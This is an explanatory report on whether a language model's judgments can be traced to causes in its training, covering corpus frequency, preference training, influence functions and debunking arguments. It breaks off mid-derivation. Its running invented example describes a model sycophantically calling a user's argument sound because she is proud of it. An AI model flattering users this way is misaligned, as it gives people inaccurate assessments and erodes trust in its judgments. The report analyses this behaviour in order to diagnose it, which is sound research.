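# Whether language models can identify the training causes of their own judgments

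## What it means to trace a judgment to its training

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People ask chat assistants built on these networks whether a historical claim is true, whether a policy is fair, or whether an essay's argument holds up. In this report, a *judgment* is a model's answer to a question of fact, value or argument quality, as distinct from its style or its refusals. Training sets all of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so in a loose sense every judgment comes from training. But that is too general to help a developer who wants to fix a bad judgment and needs to know which part of training produced it, or a user who is deciding whether to trust a judgment and needs to know whether its origin gives any reason for doubt.

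Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, the corpus. The result is the *base model*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the network learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. In *preference training*, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the network more likely to produce the preferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers, and then trains the first network to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the network directly on the comparisons. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

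*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion tokens strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and 50 or 100 billion more teach the model to handle long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning follow, using far less data. For the predecessor, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text against 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 examples for reinforcement learning. The preference data is small enough that someone who suspects it shaped a judgment could conceivably read a good sample of it.

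### Three suspects and an invented case

*Sycophancy* is moving a judgment towards what the user believes or wants to hear. A *preference-training artifact* is an unintended tendency that preference training produced. *Corpus frequency* is how often a word, claim or pairing of terms occurs in the pretraining text. A model may be more likely to endorse what occurs there often.

In an invented case, a user tells a model that she has worked on an argument for months and thinks it finally succeeds. Her premises are that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, that nobody can wrong a person who does not exist, and that the dead do not exist. She concludes that breaking a promise to a dead person is not wrong, provided it wrongs nobody living. The model replies that the argument is sound, meaning that the conclusion follows and the premises are all true. The conclusion does follow, but philosophers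 dispute the premises.

If sycophancy produced the verdict, the verdict should change when the user's attitude does. If the user presents the same four lines as the work of a rival they think is confused, the model should start finding flaws in the premises.

An artifact of preference training could look quite different. Suppose the people who compared answers preferred a clear, encouraging verdict on anything neatly laid out. The model would call the argument sound no matter who held it, and would also call an equally neat argument for the opposite conclusion sound. Checkpoints from before preference training should not do this.

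If the judgment comes from corpus frequency, the base model should already lean towards "sound", because the idea that death cannot harm the dead has circulated since Epicurus. The lean should persist with a hostile user but weaken for an argument of the same form on a subject that few people have written about.

The model may also have reached its verdict by working through the steps and assessing the premises. If it did, removing the premise that the dead do not exist should change the verdict, because the conclusion no longer follows without it.

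These explanations overlap. "Sycophancy" describes how a verdict varies with the user, whatever the cause, while "preference-training artifact" describes where a verdict came from. A sycophantic verdict may come from preference training, or the model may have picked up the habit from pretraining text in which people agree with one another. Researchers can measure which stage introduces the habit by comparing checkpoints.

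### A cause is a difference between two models

A *training cause* of a judgment is a feature of training without which the model would have judged differently. In the notation of causal statistics, *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) writes the effect of a feature as $Y(1) - Y(0)$, where $Y(1)$ is the behaviour of the model trained with the feature and $Y(0)$ is the behaviour of the model trained without it. Only one of these models exists, so researchers have to train the other or estimate what it would have done.

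The estimate depends on what exactly one asks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a training example as

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

where $q$ is the query, $\theta$ the actual model, $\theta^{\text{cf}}$ the counterfactual one, and $B$ a number that measures the behaviour in question. Three choices hide in this formula: the measure $B$, the change made to the data (deleting an example, say, or giving it more weight), and the process that turns the changed data into a new model. Li and colleagues varied each choice on a small image classifier, simple enough for them to compute the exact answers. The ranking of training examples changed along with the choices. The ranking from re-optimizing the model after a minute change in an example's weight was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from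 a single training step on that example. So two methods can disagree about which example mattered without either having made an error.

In the case of the dead promisee, the odds the model gives to "sound" over "unsound" are a better choice of $B$ than the common default, the loss on the query, which is roughly how improbable a given text is under the model. If that text is the whole reply, the loss depends mostly on two hundred words of courtesy rather than the one word that carries the verdict, so the method will find the training examples that made the model courteous. In their experiments on language models, Li and colleagues found that the choice of behaviour measure made a large difference to how well attribution worked.

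Chance also complicates tracing a judgment to its training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same dataset can yield different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. *f-INE* (2025) gives an example with two suspect data points. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every training run, while removing the second raises it by 1% in only one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will probably see no effect from removing the second point, and someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model will gain most from removing it.

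Averages across training runs may not explain the verdict a user got from one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how a particular model would have behaved if trained on different data. If half of all models trained on a corpus would call the user's argument sound and half would not, the verdict is partly due to randomness in the training run, which can't be attributed to any document.

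### What can be blamed

The smallest possible training cause of a judgment is a single example. One can test it by deleting the example, retraining the model, and checking whether the judgment changes. For a common claim, it almost never will. If four thousand web pages repeat the Epicurean claim, any one of them is dispensable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists this kind of redundancy among the factors that lower the performance of attribution methods.

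Deleting all four thousand pages tests the effect of a dataset, or of a subset of one. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal version of this test, which is to remove the subset, retrain under the same procedure, and compare the two models' loss on the query. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a common shortcut is to add up the estimated effects of the individual examples. This can fail badly when the pages are redundant, because four thousand effects of nearly zero can add up to very little even when the pages together determine the verdict.

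A training stage is another kind of candidate cause. Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect by imagining a run that skips its updates and carries out all the others. For the last stage, the model without it is simply the previous checkpoint. Removing SFT is harder because preference training would have started from different weights, and no checkpoint from the actual run is the model it would have produced. Zhang and colleagues approximate that model mathematically instead of training it. Developers occasionally do train something close to it. For example, the RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

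The objective, the rule by which training scores the network, can also be a cause. A developer could use the same preference data for DPO, which pushes the model towards the winning answer and away from the losing one, or could train the model only to imitate the winning answers. If the model flatters users after DPO but not after imitation, the data alone doesn't explain the flattery. Because training needs some objective, a claim that the objective caused a judgment always involves a comparison with another objective, and anyone making that claim should name the other objective.

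The counterfactual definition has two known weaknesses. Suppose that sycophancy alone would have produced the verdict "sound", and that corpus frequency alone would have too. Removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so the definition counts neither as a cause. An investigator has to remove both together, or measure the probability of "sound", which may drop even if the verdict stays the same. The other weakness appears in work on human belief. In *Irrelevant Influences*, an essay on what people should do when they learn where their beliefs came from, Vavova (2016) observes that some influences are so basic that the believer would not have existed without them. Pretraining is a similar influence on a model. Without it, the model would produce noise instead of a different judgment of the argument, so it is more useful to ask about the effects of particular parts of the corpus.

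### The prompt and the training can both be causes

Suppose the model calls the argument sound when the user is proud of it and unsound when she is not. The user's pride explains the "sound" verdict, and so does training that taught the model to follow users. These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The first is about how the verdict would change with a different prompt and the same model, and the second is about how it would change with different training and the same prompt. Here either change would have flipped the verdict. The actual model would have called the argument unsound if the user had sounded doubtful, and a less deferential model would have called it unsound despite her pride. Each cause therefore had its effect only because the other was present.

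Testing for a prompt cause and testing for a training cause can take very different amounts of compute. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses counterfactual answers from the model itself to label whether a suggestion in the prompt influenced what it wrote, and trains the model to report such influences. Labels from one counterfactual answer worked about as well as labels from four. Establishing a prompt cause can therefore take just one more query, while establishing a training cause may require a second model. Finding the prompt cause also leaves the training cause unknown. A user who learns that her pride swayed the verdict still doesn't know which data, stage or objective made the model so easy to sway.

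### When an origin discredits a judgment

In philosophy, a *debunking argument* attacks a belief through its origin. Vavova's main example is G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova defines an *irrelevant influence* as one that affected a belief without bearing on its truth. Cohen's choice of school and the pride of the user whose promisee is dead both fit this definition.

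But irrelevant influences affect so many beliefs that if each one discredited the belief it influenced, nobody would be entitled to believe much. Trained systems raise a similar problem. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a "credibility trap" for what AI systems say about their inner states, in which training a system either to claim or to deny consciousness makes the resulting statements suspect. If being produced by training were enough to discredit an output, it would discredit every output equally, including correct arithmetic.

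The condition has to be narrower. An origin discredits a judgment when the process would have produced the same verdict whether or not the verdict was true. This is a matter of degree. Suppose a model endorses a user's claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Given 200 claims, half of them true, it endorses 90 true ones and 80 false ones. A reader who was 50% confident in a claim should therefore move to 90/170, or about 53%, on seeing the model endorse it. The endorsement is almost no evidence, even though approving 90% of true claims would look respectable in a report. If the model endorsed only 20% of false claims, the same endorsement would take the reader to 82%. The first model's rejections are rarer than its endorsements but more informative. It rejects 10 true claims and 20 false ones, so a rejection should take the reader from 50% down to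 33%.

So we need to know both what caused a judgment and whether that cause tends to produce true judgments on the subject. A model's judgment about the boiling point of water may be driven by how often a claim appears in its training data, which does no harm because people mostly write the truth about it. The same cause is more worrying where a catchy error has spread widely.

One reply to all debunking, which Vavova attributes to Ronald Dworkin, is that a person with good reasons can count it as luck that her upbringing led her to them. Vavova answers with a case of priming. You read some data on pet therapy, find it compelling, and then learn that the experimenters had subliminally primed half the participants to find it so. You can't rule out that the priming swayed you by recalling how compelling the data was. Vavova's principle is that your reason for thinking you are mistaken, or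 not, has to be independent of the belief in question and the arguments for it. The same principle applies when a user asks a model to look again at an argument. If a bias towards the user produced "sound" the first time, a second "sound" from the same model in the same conversation is not independent of the first. The model's endorsement loses its force, but this doesn't make the argument about the dead unsound, and the user can still weigh the premises herself.

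Measuring the two rates requires knowing which claims are true, and moral philosophy has no agreed set of answers to check against. Cohen's case suggests a way to detect error without them. He had no reason to think either school better at finding the truth, and the schools disagreed, so if there is a fact of the matter, something was leading people into error. Likewise, if a model calls the same argument sound when talking to its author and unsound when talking to the author's rival, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody knows which. This inconsistency is a fault even if, as some philosophers hold, one body of evidence can permit more than one rational response. Vavova notes that on such views people can still violate their own standards, and a rule that varies with the listener's mood hardly counts as one.

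An origin story can also fail because it is too general. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two forms of argument that use a language model's causal history to deny it mental states. The first is the *superfluity* argument, that the history already explains the behaviour, so there is no need to suppose a capacity behind it. The second is the *exclusion* argument, that a system with that kind of history cannot have the capacity. Applied to judgments, the superfluity argument would be "it called the argument sound because training rewarded approval, so there is no need to suppose that it assessed anything", and the exclusion argument would be "a system trained on text cannot assess arguments".

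Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a debunking explanation to make another explanation superfluous. The two must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking one must be better. "It only predicts the next token" fails the first condition, since predicting how a proof continues may itself require reasoning. It also does badly on the second, because it fits any output and so can't be used to predict a particular one. "It approves what the user is proud of" does compete with "it assessed the premises", and it yields a prediction that a few hours of queries could refute. Exclusion arguments are harder to make, because they need an account of what assessing an argument requires, and there is no agreed account.

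### Who can look

The methods for finding training causes require different resources, and few people have all of them. Researchers can count text in the corpus or ask the model. They can also use *influence functions*, which estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight; *model diffing*, which compares the outputs, activations or weights of two checkpoints; and *counterfactual retraining*, which means training the model again with the suspected data removed or altered.

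| Tool | What it needs | Model in conversation | Outside researcher | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corpus counts | Pretraining data | No | Fully open models | Yes |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | No | Fully open models | Yes |
| Attribution to preference data | Preference data, usually weights too | No | Where the data is public | Yes |
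| Model diffing | Two checkpoints, with weights for any look inside | No | Every stage of fully open models; often base and final versions of open-weight ones | Yes |
| Counterfactual retraining | Training data, a starting checkpoint, a retraining budget | No | Small models or late stages | Yes, at a cost |

"No" in the third column applies to a model that has only its prompt. Its weights produce its answers, but it cannot open them as a file or compare them with an earlier version. A model with search tools and an open corpus is in the same position as the outside researchers. Whether its self-report contains any information that they lack is a separate and much harder question.

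How well researchers can trace a judgment to its training depends on how open the model is. An open-weight release includes the final weights and sometimes the base model, though Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B came without one. A fully open release also includes the training data and intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied both kinds of model, but could follow how the model changed from stage to stage only in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Outsiders studying a closed model have little more than its answers to work with.

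Cost limits how much retraining an experimenter can do. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That would pay for a single run testing one suspected cause, with no repeat runs to average out chance. But about 47 of those days went on the base model and only nine on everything after it, including repeated runs to tune the settings. An experimenter who suspects preference training can start from the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and repeat only part of the nine days' work.

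## Checking whether a judgment follows the frequency of text in the corpus

Counting text takes far less computation than retraining a model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted about 10,000 terms in roughly two trillion tokens of pretraining text, which took 900 CPUs about a day. Counts alone can't establish a training cause, because that requires comparing two models, but they can help a developer decide whether corpus frequency is a plausible enough cause to justify retraining.

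The investigator turns the judgment into countable terms, counts them in the corpus, and checks whether the model's verdicts follow the counts. The investigator then changes the data to see whether the verdicts change too.

### From a judgment to a count

Researchers can easily count texts related to a simple fact. They split "Paris is the capital of France" into a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris), then count the texts that mention both the subject and the object. They leave out the relation because people word it in many ways. The count therefore includes hotel reviews and football reports that mention Paris and France without saying which city is the capital. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) checked the documents that such a search returns in *Rewriting History*. They found that most were broadly relevant, but only a fraction contained enough information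 to answer the question.

Several tools can count how often text occurs in a corpus. Infini-gram, an index for very large corpora, counts occurrences of a word string of any length. What's in My Big Data? (WIMBD) counts terms and how often pairs of terms occur in the same document. Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search because training splits documents into sequences of fixed length, so two names at opposite ends of a long article may never appear in the same sequence. Whole-document counts were only about 6% too high. Batch Search can also count what a model had seen by a given checkpoint.

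OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built on infini-gram, finds passages in a model's training data that match parts of its answer word for word. A match shows where the wording could have come from, but not that the model would have answered differently without that passage.

The length of the word sequences being counted also matters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares 1,314 checkpoints from three architectures. As pretraining went on, the models' predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer sequences. Single-word counts may therefore fit an early checkpoint well but a later one badly.

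### Relating the counts to the verdicts

The early studies were correlational. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) and McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on test items containing more common terms, and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that frequency predicts factual accuracy. These results left open whether frequency itself helps or whether questions about well-known things are just easier. The studies also measured accuracy rather than which judgments models tend to make.

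Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, looked at the verdicts themselves. One of their questions is whether France or Brazil is larger. The pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. A model that follows frequency will pick France, and a model that has learned the areas will pick Brazil. At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a regression to the model's choices, which can be written as

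$$P(\text{model picks } e_1) = \sigma\left(b + w_f \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of times the two countries have occurred in training so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their true areas, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The constant $b$ captures a preference for whichever country the question names first or last. To see how much each feature mattered, they removed it and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices.

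In small models trained from scratch, frequency was at first the best predictor of the models' answers. Its importance peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000. Position in the question then became the best predictor, followed later by the true areas, provided the training data held enough worked comparisons. Checkpoints of OLMo 2, up to 32 billion parameters, went through the phases in the same order, though some tasks and model sizes skipped one. So a model can follow frequency early in pretraining and largely stop doing so later. Even late in training, however, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was also the country with more mentions.

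Measuring a judgment by the probability a model gives to a text can itself create a frequency effect, because that probability depends heavily on how common the words are. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared human novelty ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words with each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Surprisal predicted the ratings best after 128 training steps, when its rank correlation with word frequency had reached 0.95. Frequency alone predicted the ratings better than surprisal did at every model size and checkpoint they tried. Someone who looked only at surprisal could have concluded that the model was recognizing novel metaphors.

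Comparing two texts built from equally rare words removes much of this problem. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) made pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using common words in some pairs and rare words in others. Rare words made sentences much less probable, but the share of pairs on which base models preferred the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The drop was larger where the judgment depended on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive form.

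For the argument about the dead promisee, an investigator could measure a model's odds of answering "sound" rather than "unsound". Because "sound" is the more common word, those odds may favor it regardless of the argument. Comparing the odds across several arguments removes most of this bias.

### Changing the data

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) described *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* as the first attempt to assess how specific properties of training data causally influence a model's predictions. They estimated the effects from observational data, without retraining. Kandpal and colleagues instead deleted every document in which the key terms of certain questions occurred together, then trained a new model from scratch. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that this removed 30% of the corpus. A cut that large also changes the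 frequencies of other words and the mix of subjects, so it is hard to tell which change altered the answers.

Nadkarni and colleagues made much smaller cuts. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, replaced some of the documents in the next 500 or 150 training steps, and reran those steps with everything else in its original order. They tested facts that the original model first got right at the end of those steps. Rerunning the steps on identical data gave slightly different results, so they averaged several runs.

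Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. This lowered accuracy on the target facts and barely affected accuracy on other facts. But the retrained models still scored 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Only replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, a far larger change, stopped the models from learning the facts. Co-occurrence in the latest stretch of data was therefore one of several causes of learning. Earlier batches may also have contributed, and so may documents that connect the subject and object indirectly.

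Nadkarni and colleagues used the same technique to reduce a gender bias. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, and the retrained models became less likely to match pronouns to stereotyped jobs. All of these interventions came early in pretraining, when a model has seen each fact relatively few times, so the effects on a finished model could be quite different.

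Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because the model has never seen them before. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) further trains existing models on 4,000 sentences about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often the sentences link each person to a keyword. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the model's preference shifted towards the person with more exposure. But the average slope was 0.054 for a Llama model and 0.531 for a Ministral model. The same imbalance in the data can have a much larger effect on one model than on another, so developers can't infer the size of the effect in their own model from an experiment on a different one.

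Chan and colleagues also sampled text so that every country appeared about equally often, which made the early phase of following frequency much weaker. When they evened out the worked comparisons as well, that phase nearly disappeared, and the small models learned to compare the areas sooner.

### Frequent words in reward models and judges

These experiments mostly concern facts. For value judgments, the most direct evidence comes from reward models, which output only a score for an answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 replies for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They also tried other wordings of the prompt.

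Christian and colleagues found that the models overvalued more frequent tokens. Pleasant words may simply be more common, so the models may have been favoring pleasantness rather than frequency. A prompt that asks for the worst thing ever can test this explanation. If it is right, frequent words should score lower on that prompt.

Even if frequent words scored higher there too, that wouldn't identify a training cause. This bias may come from pretraining, since reward models inherit some of their value biases from their base models, but people who preferred plainly worded answers could also have taught it. One-word replies are also an extreme case, because two essays on the same subject use mostly the same common words, so word frequency can make less difference to which one scores higher.

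In other cases, corpus counts don't explain a preference at all. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained small models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia after removing every noun phrase with more than one modifier. The models had never seen phrases like "these two dogs", yet they preferred the normal order to orders like "two these dogs" in 70% to 76% of test items. Differences in how often each kind of modifier occurred didn't account for the pattern. The preference was strongest for pairs of a demonstrative ("these") and a numeral, although demonstratives were by far the rarest modifiers in the corpus, with 124,234 occurrences against about 4.2 million for adjectives.

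Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tried pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Adjectives had the highest average PMI with their nouns and demonstratives the lowest. That fits a proposed explanation of why people place adjectives closest to the noun, but PMI did not predict the models' preferences. Word order is very different from argument quality, but the result is still relevant when a corpus search finds no matches. A count of zero rules out direct repetition of the phrase as the cause of a preference, but other sentences in the corpus may still have produced it.

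The size of a frequency effect can depend on which of two competing forms becomes more frequent. English speakers say "explain the plan to Mary" and avoid "explain Mary the plan". *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments on GPT-2 with verbs that can take either pattern. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form moved the model's preference by 0.73 on the study's scale, while tripling that of the unconventional form moved it by 0.29 in the other direction. If the preference depended only on frequency, the two effects should have been about equal.

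Frequency may also affect how firmly a model holds to its verdict. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on whether user requests were safe, with and without a note explaining unfamiliar terms. The models changed their verdicts less often on requests made up of common words. This correlation fits two explanations. Frequent exposure to words may make verdicts harder to change, or a note about a rare word may be more likely to contain something the model didn't know, in which case it is right to change the verdict.

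A second experiment suggests that some of the rigidity has little to do with word frequency. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on one dataset, though more than 15% should have changed under the new definition. The models adapted more than twice as well when the researchers kept the same definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The requests contained the same words in both cases, so the difference must come from the safety framing. Later safety training is a more likely cause of this effect than the frequency of the words in the requests.

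### Estimating frequency when the corpus is closed

Alloula and colleagues took their word counts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the judges' own training data. Merullo and colleagues' method can estimate the counts from the model itself if its weights are open.

Their method relies on how a model represents facts. When a model processes "John Lennon is a lead singer of", a middle layer produces a vector $\mathbf{s}$ for Lennon, and the last layer produces a vector $\mathbf{o}$ for the Beatles. For some relations, a single linear map, $\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + b$, approximates the complicated computation between the two vectors well for almost every subject. Merullo and colleagues fitted one map to each relation from eight examples. They tested whether the map gave the same answers as the model, and whether edits to $\mathbf{s}$ based on the map could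 change the model's answer to a chosen one.

The success of these edits correlated with how often the subject and object appeared together in training ($r = 0.82$). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average nearly always had a good linear map. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

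Merullo and colleagues then ran this in reverse. They trained a regression to predict frequency from the quality of the map, and counted a prediction as correct if it came within a factor of ten of the true count. On relations held out from the fitting, it was correct about 70% of the time for single terms. To imitate a closed corpus, they fitted it on one model and applied it to another with different pretraining data:

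| Predicted count | Model tested | Linear-map features | Output probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Single term | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pair of terms | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pair of terms | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Pair counts look easier to predict only because they are close together, so guessing the average already does well. On OLMo the method beat that guess by one point. Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 occurrences with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. An investigator could use the method to tell a very common name from a rare one, but it is too coarse to show which of two rival claims appears more often in a closed corpus.

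### True claims are often the common ones

Even if an investigator has the counts and the model's verdicts follow them closely, that doesn't show that the model is insensitive to truth, because people repeat true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs of rival claims, the true claim is the more common one. A model that always picks the more common claim and a model that always picks the true one would give the same answers on those 90 pairs. The models differ only on the other ten, and a random sample of a few pairs may contain none of them.

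In Chan and colleagues' data, larger countries are mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one will therefore do better than chance, and its answers are some evidence of size even though they are based on frequency. They are misleading for pairs like France and Brazil, where the smaller country is mentioned more often, and an investigator has to look for such pairs on purpose.

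*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applies a similar idea to claims that sound true. The prompt contains claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test items are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do badly on these items. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility.

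Another approach is to hold frequency equal and see whether any preference for truth remains. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Simply asking whether a model prefers the correct solution to the erroneous one is misleading. If errors can take $N$ forms, a model that only reproduces frequencies may give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/$N$, and so appear to prefer the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all possible errors together:

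$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. The truth was still preferred over one false rule of a different construction, for reasons that remain unclear. These are tiny models doing school mathematics, but the difference between random and consistent errors matters for judgments because popular misconceptions tend to be consistent. If people repeat the same wrong theory as often as the right one, a model may have no preference for the right one.

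A model can use the context in which a claim appears, as well as its frequency, to judge whether it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were false, and two false ones appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore lower its training loss by learning to recognize unreliable pages, and it may discount a claim that occurs mostly on them, whereas a raw count of the claim's occurrences gives those pages full weight.

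### Why a verdict is harder to count than a fact

Chan and colleagues could measure how often each country appears by adding up the counts for a handful of names. No such list exists for the judgment that nobody can wrong the dead, because closely related views can be expressed in almost entirely different words, such as "posthumous harm is impossible", "death is nothing to us" and "you can't hurt a corpse". A search for texts containing both "death" and "harm" will miss most of these and return irrelevant texts, such as road-safety leaflets, along with philosophy that argues the opposite. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations for a related reason. Language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris".

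Splitting, which made Krestnikov's simple comparison misleading, can also distort the count. Suppose 4,000 pages endorse a claim in the same phrase, and 6,000 reject it in sixty different phrasings, with a hundred pages for each. An investigator who searches for the most common phrase on each side will find 4,000 endorsements and 100 rejections, although most of the pages reject the claim.

Nadkarni and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that had no obvious pair of names to search for. They used two retrieval methods to find relevant documents: BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and DPR, which compares learned vectors meant to capture meaning. Replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highly and training again lowered accuracy by 12.7 to 41.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the question set. Replacing the documents that DPR found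 lowered accuracy less in every case, although DPR should have handled paraphrase better. Even after the BM25 documents were replaced, accuracy stayed about 20 points or more above what always giving the most common answer would achieve. Much of the support for the answers therefore came from text that the search had missed or that the model had already seen.

An investigator could use search to collect passages and then label each one as endorsing or rejecting the claim. Labelling thousands of passages by hand is slow. A language model would be faster, but if it shares the bias under investigation, it may mislabel passages in the direction of that bias. Influence functions avoid labelling because they score each document by its estimated effect on the verdict, whatever words it uses.

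## Influence functions: estimating which training examples mattered

An influence function scores each training example by how much a slight change in the example's weight in training would alter a *query*. The query is a number computed from the model's output, such as the loss on the verdict "sound". Hampel introduced the technique into statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The investigator chooses the query, and the scores depend heavily on that choice.

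### Deriving the score

Deleting every example in turn would take one training run per example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, show how to get from that ideal to a formula that needs no retraining. Let $L(\theta, z)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on example $z$, and suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$:

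$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, z_i) + \epsilon\, L(\theta, z).$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the actual model, $\theta^*$. Setting it to $-1/n$ deletes the example.

At a minimum, the gradient of this sum (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero. When $\epsilon$ changes slightly, the minimum moves, and how far it moves depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes that curvature. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition gives

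$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. For a deletion, the estimated change is $1/n$ times

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(\theta^*, q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

The score is therefore the product of the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian, and the training example's gradient. A positive score means deleting the example should raise the loss on the query, so the example supported that output.

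Take a model with only two weights and a Hessian of $\text{diag}(4, 1)$, so that the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Example A has gradient $(2, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 1)$. Then

$$I(A) = 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 = 0.5, \qquad I(B) = 1\cdot 1\cdot 1 = 1.$$

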